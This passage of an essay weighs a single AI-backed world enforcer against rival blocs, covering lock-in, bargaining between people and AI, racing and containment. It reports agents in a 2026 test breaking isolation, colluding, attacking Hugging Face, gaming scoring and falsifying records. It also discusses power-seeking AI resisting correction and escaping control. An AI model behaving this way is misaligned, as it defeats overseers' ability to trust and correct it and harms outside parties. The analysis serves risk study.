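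AI systems could also refuse abusive orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them not to help with coups, outside experts to check them for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. If every copy of a military AI refused illegal orders, it could be a stronger safeguard than Xu was, because nobody could intimidate it or find another copy that would obey. But people who controlled its training could remove the rule, and people who controlled the legislature could make the orders legal.

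A machine that can refuse its commanders is also harder for them to correct. One compromise is a machine that can refuse orders but never resists when its overseers shut it down or retrain it. A would-be dictator could still retrain it, though this would take time and might require help from people who could object.

### Could a tyranny last for centuries?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have often softened or fallen because of changes in leadership. After Stalin and Mao died, some of their successors believed less strongly in the system and could see that freer countries were richer. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries for leaders to envy or for their subjects to flee to.

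Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. No data could support these figures, but the gap between them shows how much his argument depends on whether other countries survive.

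Caplan wrote before modern AI and worried mainly about technologies such as life extension and genetic screening for personality. AI might solve the succession problem more simply, by carrying out a dead ruler's wishes. It could also monitor the ruler's colleagues for early signs of doubt.

A tyranny can survive even when other countries are freer. North Korea has lasted since 1948, through two successions, beside a neighbour that became far richer and freer. Rival blocs would also be a poor safeguard if all were totalitarian, as in the world Orwell feared. Caplan's argument therefore supports rivalry only if at least one bloc stays reasonably free, which may be difficult during a long confrontation.

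A tyranny that frightened everyone into obedience might never fight a major war or kill people on that scale, but it would still be a catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept that a single regime would avoid catastrophic conflict and still reasonably oppose it.

### Goals that never change

Institutions tend to drift from their original purpose as their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could prevent this. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals, including AI systems that understood them, and keep copies in many places. It could consult those systems when new questions arose, and restore any working system that had drifted.

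*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the US Constitution. The comparison also shows the danger, because both men supported a constitution that protected slavery.

Frequent checks between copies could make the record extremely durable. Suppose an institution compares its copies once a year and replaces any that differ from the majority, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupt at the same check is about 0.03% a year, or 26% over a thousand years. With 11 copies, the chance is about 0.04% over a million years.

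Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a lone AI-backed enforcer could probably pursue its goals competently for at least millions of years. They assume that people can align AI with the chosen goals and that nothing outside the enforcer is strong enough to disrupt it. They think outside disruption could be prevented if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the enforcer and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this would be technically possible, but don't argue that anyone will do it.

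This would greatly reduce the risk of a violent collapse like those of past empires. But copying also preserves original mistakes, so if the founders wrote a bad rule, all 11 copies would contain it.

Making an institution more durable can therefore be good for a long time and bad after that. Suppose an ordinary regime starts out decent, with a 1% chance each year of turning abusive and, once abusive, a 5% chance each year of recovering. Now suppose AI cuts the chance of turning abusive to 0.1% and the chance of recovering to 0.05%.

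| Years after the start | Chance the ordinary regime is abusive | Chance the AI-preserved regime is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 200 | 17% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 52% |

The AI-preserved regime is safer for nearly two centuries but much worse in the long run, because it rarely recovers. If it started out abusive, it would be worse from the beginning.

The founders could make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on nuclear attacks, and leave the rest open to change. They could also give the regime an expiry date. The US Constitution put an expiry date on one of its rules when it barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it as soon as it could. Congress could enforce that ban, but nobody could force a regime with a monopoly of force to disband on time, so the expiry date would have to be one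 of the goals its AI systems preserved.

### If the enforcer stops obeying

In the cases so far, the AI has done what someone wanted. Rendall and colleagues think a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but warn that the AI might end up at the top of that hierarchy itself if it escaped human control.

An AI enforcer could be dangerous without hating people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI with the wrong goals would have reasons to seek power and resist correction. Most such systems would first have to acquire weapons and surveillance, but an enforcement regime would start with both, along with human staff used to carrying out its decisions.

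Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But AI that seeks power might not succeed in taking it, and these researchers were forecasting something nobody had experienced.

People may also stop worrying too early. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the way states have come to act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far. A regime that had kept the peace for 30 years would find it hard to justify spending heavily to prevent its own AI from rebelling.

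If people and AI systems came into conflict, they might still prefer a settlement to a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon and Powell's bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He argues that the usual reasons bargaining fails would be especially strong.

The two sides would probably disagree about who would win. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and benchmark scores can't be converted into a chance of victory. Many people might think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back, and so put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to offer anything.

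Promises would also be hard to trust, because AI systems could improve quickly and unpredictably, creating the same commitment problem that rising and falling states face. A dispute over an off switch is especially hard to settle. An AI system that accepted one in return for legal rights would lose much of its power to defend those rights, while people who gave up the switch in return for a promise of obedience would have no easy way to enforce that promise.

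A war could also be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes avoided total war by recognising obvious stopping points, such as a river, a national border or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. People and AI systems might struggle to reach that level of trust. AI systems might have no cities or civilians that humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

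Goldstein's analysis does not apply to an AI vastly stronger than people, because it would have little need to bargain. A lone enforcer might eventually be that strong. The analysis is more useful for the years before then, when the regime's AI would have some weapons but human governments could still resist.

Several of the remedies Goldstein suggests would be easier under a single regime. It could limit how fast AI improved without worrying that a rival would overtake it, whereas two blocs would need an agreement they could both verify. It could also use AI systems with very different designs, which might find it harder to act together. Goldstein borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. People overseeing many AI systems could be in a similar position.

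### Agents that found each other

An incident in July 2026 shows that AI systems can be hard to keep separate. OpenAI meant to isolate AI agents from one another while testing them on cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

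METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

The agents in the incident were trying to pass a test, so their behavior does not show that AI systems want to rule the world. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the report, quotes an agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. But trying to pass a test the wrong way could be disastrous in an enforcement regime. If developers rewarded an AI system for reducing the number of recorded violations, it might learn to alter the record.

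The incident also weakens the case for relying on many copies that check each other. In the earlier calculation, 11 copies were almost perfectly reliable because they failed independently. If the same flaw affects every copy, or if the copies can secretly agree on an answer, 11 may be no safer than one.

METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, with so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. One critic in the online discussion wanted outside investigators to have much fuller access, like that given to transport accident investigators. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

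The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has had a similar problem. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in its own tests had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. It described this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

A regime would need to catch this behaviour before it did serious harm, which is getting harder. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected. Developers could still reverse this, and the tests cover today's models rather than a future enforcer. But nobody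 can currently promise that an AI system controlling the world's weapons would stay within its instructions.

### Rivals in a hurry

All of this applies to rival blocs too, since each would have AI systems that could fail. Rivals might also spend less on safety for fear of falling behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will work safely if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. If the winner's AI fails, every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself,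 and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's skill. If the leader chooses safety *s* and is ahead in skill by *d*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it will try to overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

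The table gives the resulting chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 means the leader could spend 30% of the cost of full safety before losing its advantage.

| Leader's advantage in skill | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

More teams make a close race more likely. If each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's abilities, or even about their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. Inspections that reveal a rival's progress without limiting it could therefore make a race less safe.

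The percentages depend on the assumption that any team can be fully safe if it goes slowly enough, so they are not forecasts. In the model, a team with no competitors always chooses full safety and always succeeds. The model leaves out laziness, overconfidence, abuse and problems that nobody knows how to solve, so Armstrong and colleagues can't use it to show that a lone enforcer would be safe.

The race in the model also ends when one team wins, so it describes how one state might come to dominate better than it describes how rival blocs would live together for decades. A state that won such a race could rule the world with an AI system it had rushed to finish. Aschenbrenner proposes that the leader use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety, and the table supports this if the lead is large. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would do so, because the Trump administration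 has sought global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Major powers that built a regime together would have less reason to hurry.

Cautious blocs might also have careless companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project had an independent 1% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 52%. Neither bloc could make the other police its own projects.

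### Could rivals contain each other's failures?

Rivalry protects the world from a failed regime only if the other bloc can contain the damage. How often that bloc would have to succeed for rivalry to be safer than a single regime depends on how much rivalry increases the chance of failure. Suppose that a single regime has a 10% chance of failing catastrophically over some period. Suppose also that two rivals fail independently, and that a catastrophe follows if both fail, or if one fails and the other can't contain the damage.

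| Chance that each rival's system fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail | Containment rate needed to match the single regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 4% | 81% |
| 30% | 42% | 9% | 98% |

Suppose a lone enforcer has a 10% chance of failing. If rivalry doesn't make either bloc's system less safe, two blocs can match that risk by containing half of the failures that affect only one system. If racing doubles each system's chance of failure, they need to contain about four-fifths. At a 32% chance each, both systems would fail more than 10% of the time, so no amount of containment would be enough. Shared flaws would make the requirement even stricter.

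Rivals would probably be best at containing slow failures with a clear location. If one bloc became a tyranny and tried to expand, the other could defend itself and its allies, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But it could do far less for the people living under the tyranny. No foreign power stopped Stalin's killings in the 1930s or Mao's famine, and intervening against a nuclear power would be even more dangerous.

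An AI that escaped control would be harder to contain. It might copy itself across borders within hours, and a biological weapon it released would spread worldwide. It could also exploit the rivalry between blocs. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that such an AI might send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world, which a losing bloc might accept.

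A second bloc would still have the advantage of its own computers, factories and weapons, and of AI systems that might be able to detect and fight the failed one. Under a single regime, any resistance would have to start with whatever the enforcer didn't control. But the second bloc could hardly destroy data centres in its rival's territory without permission, because the rival's government might mistake the attack for the start of a war.

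The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident illustrates the difficulty. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced anything. Sweden could raise the alarm, but it depended on the Soviet Union to put out the fire. A government whose military AI had failed would have even more reason to keep quiet, since admitting the failure would tell a rival that its defences weren't working.
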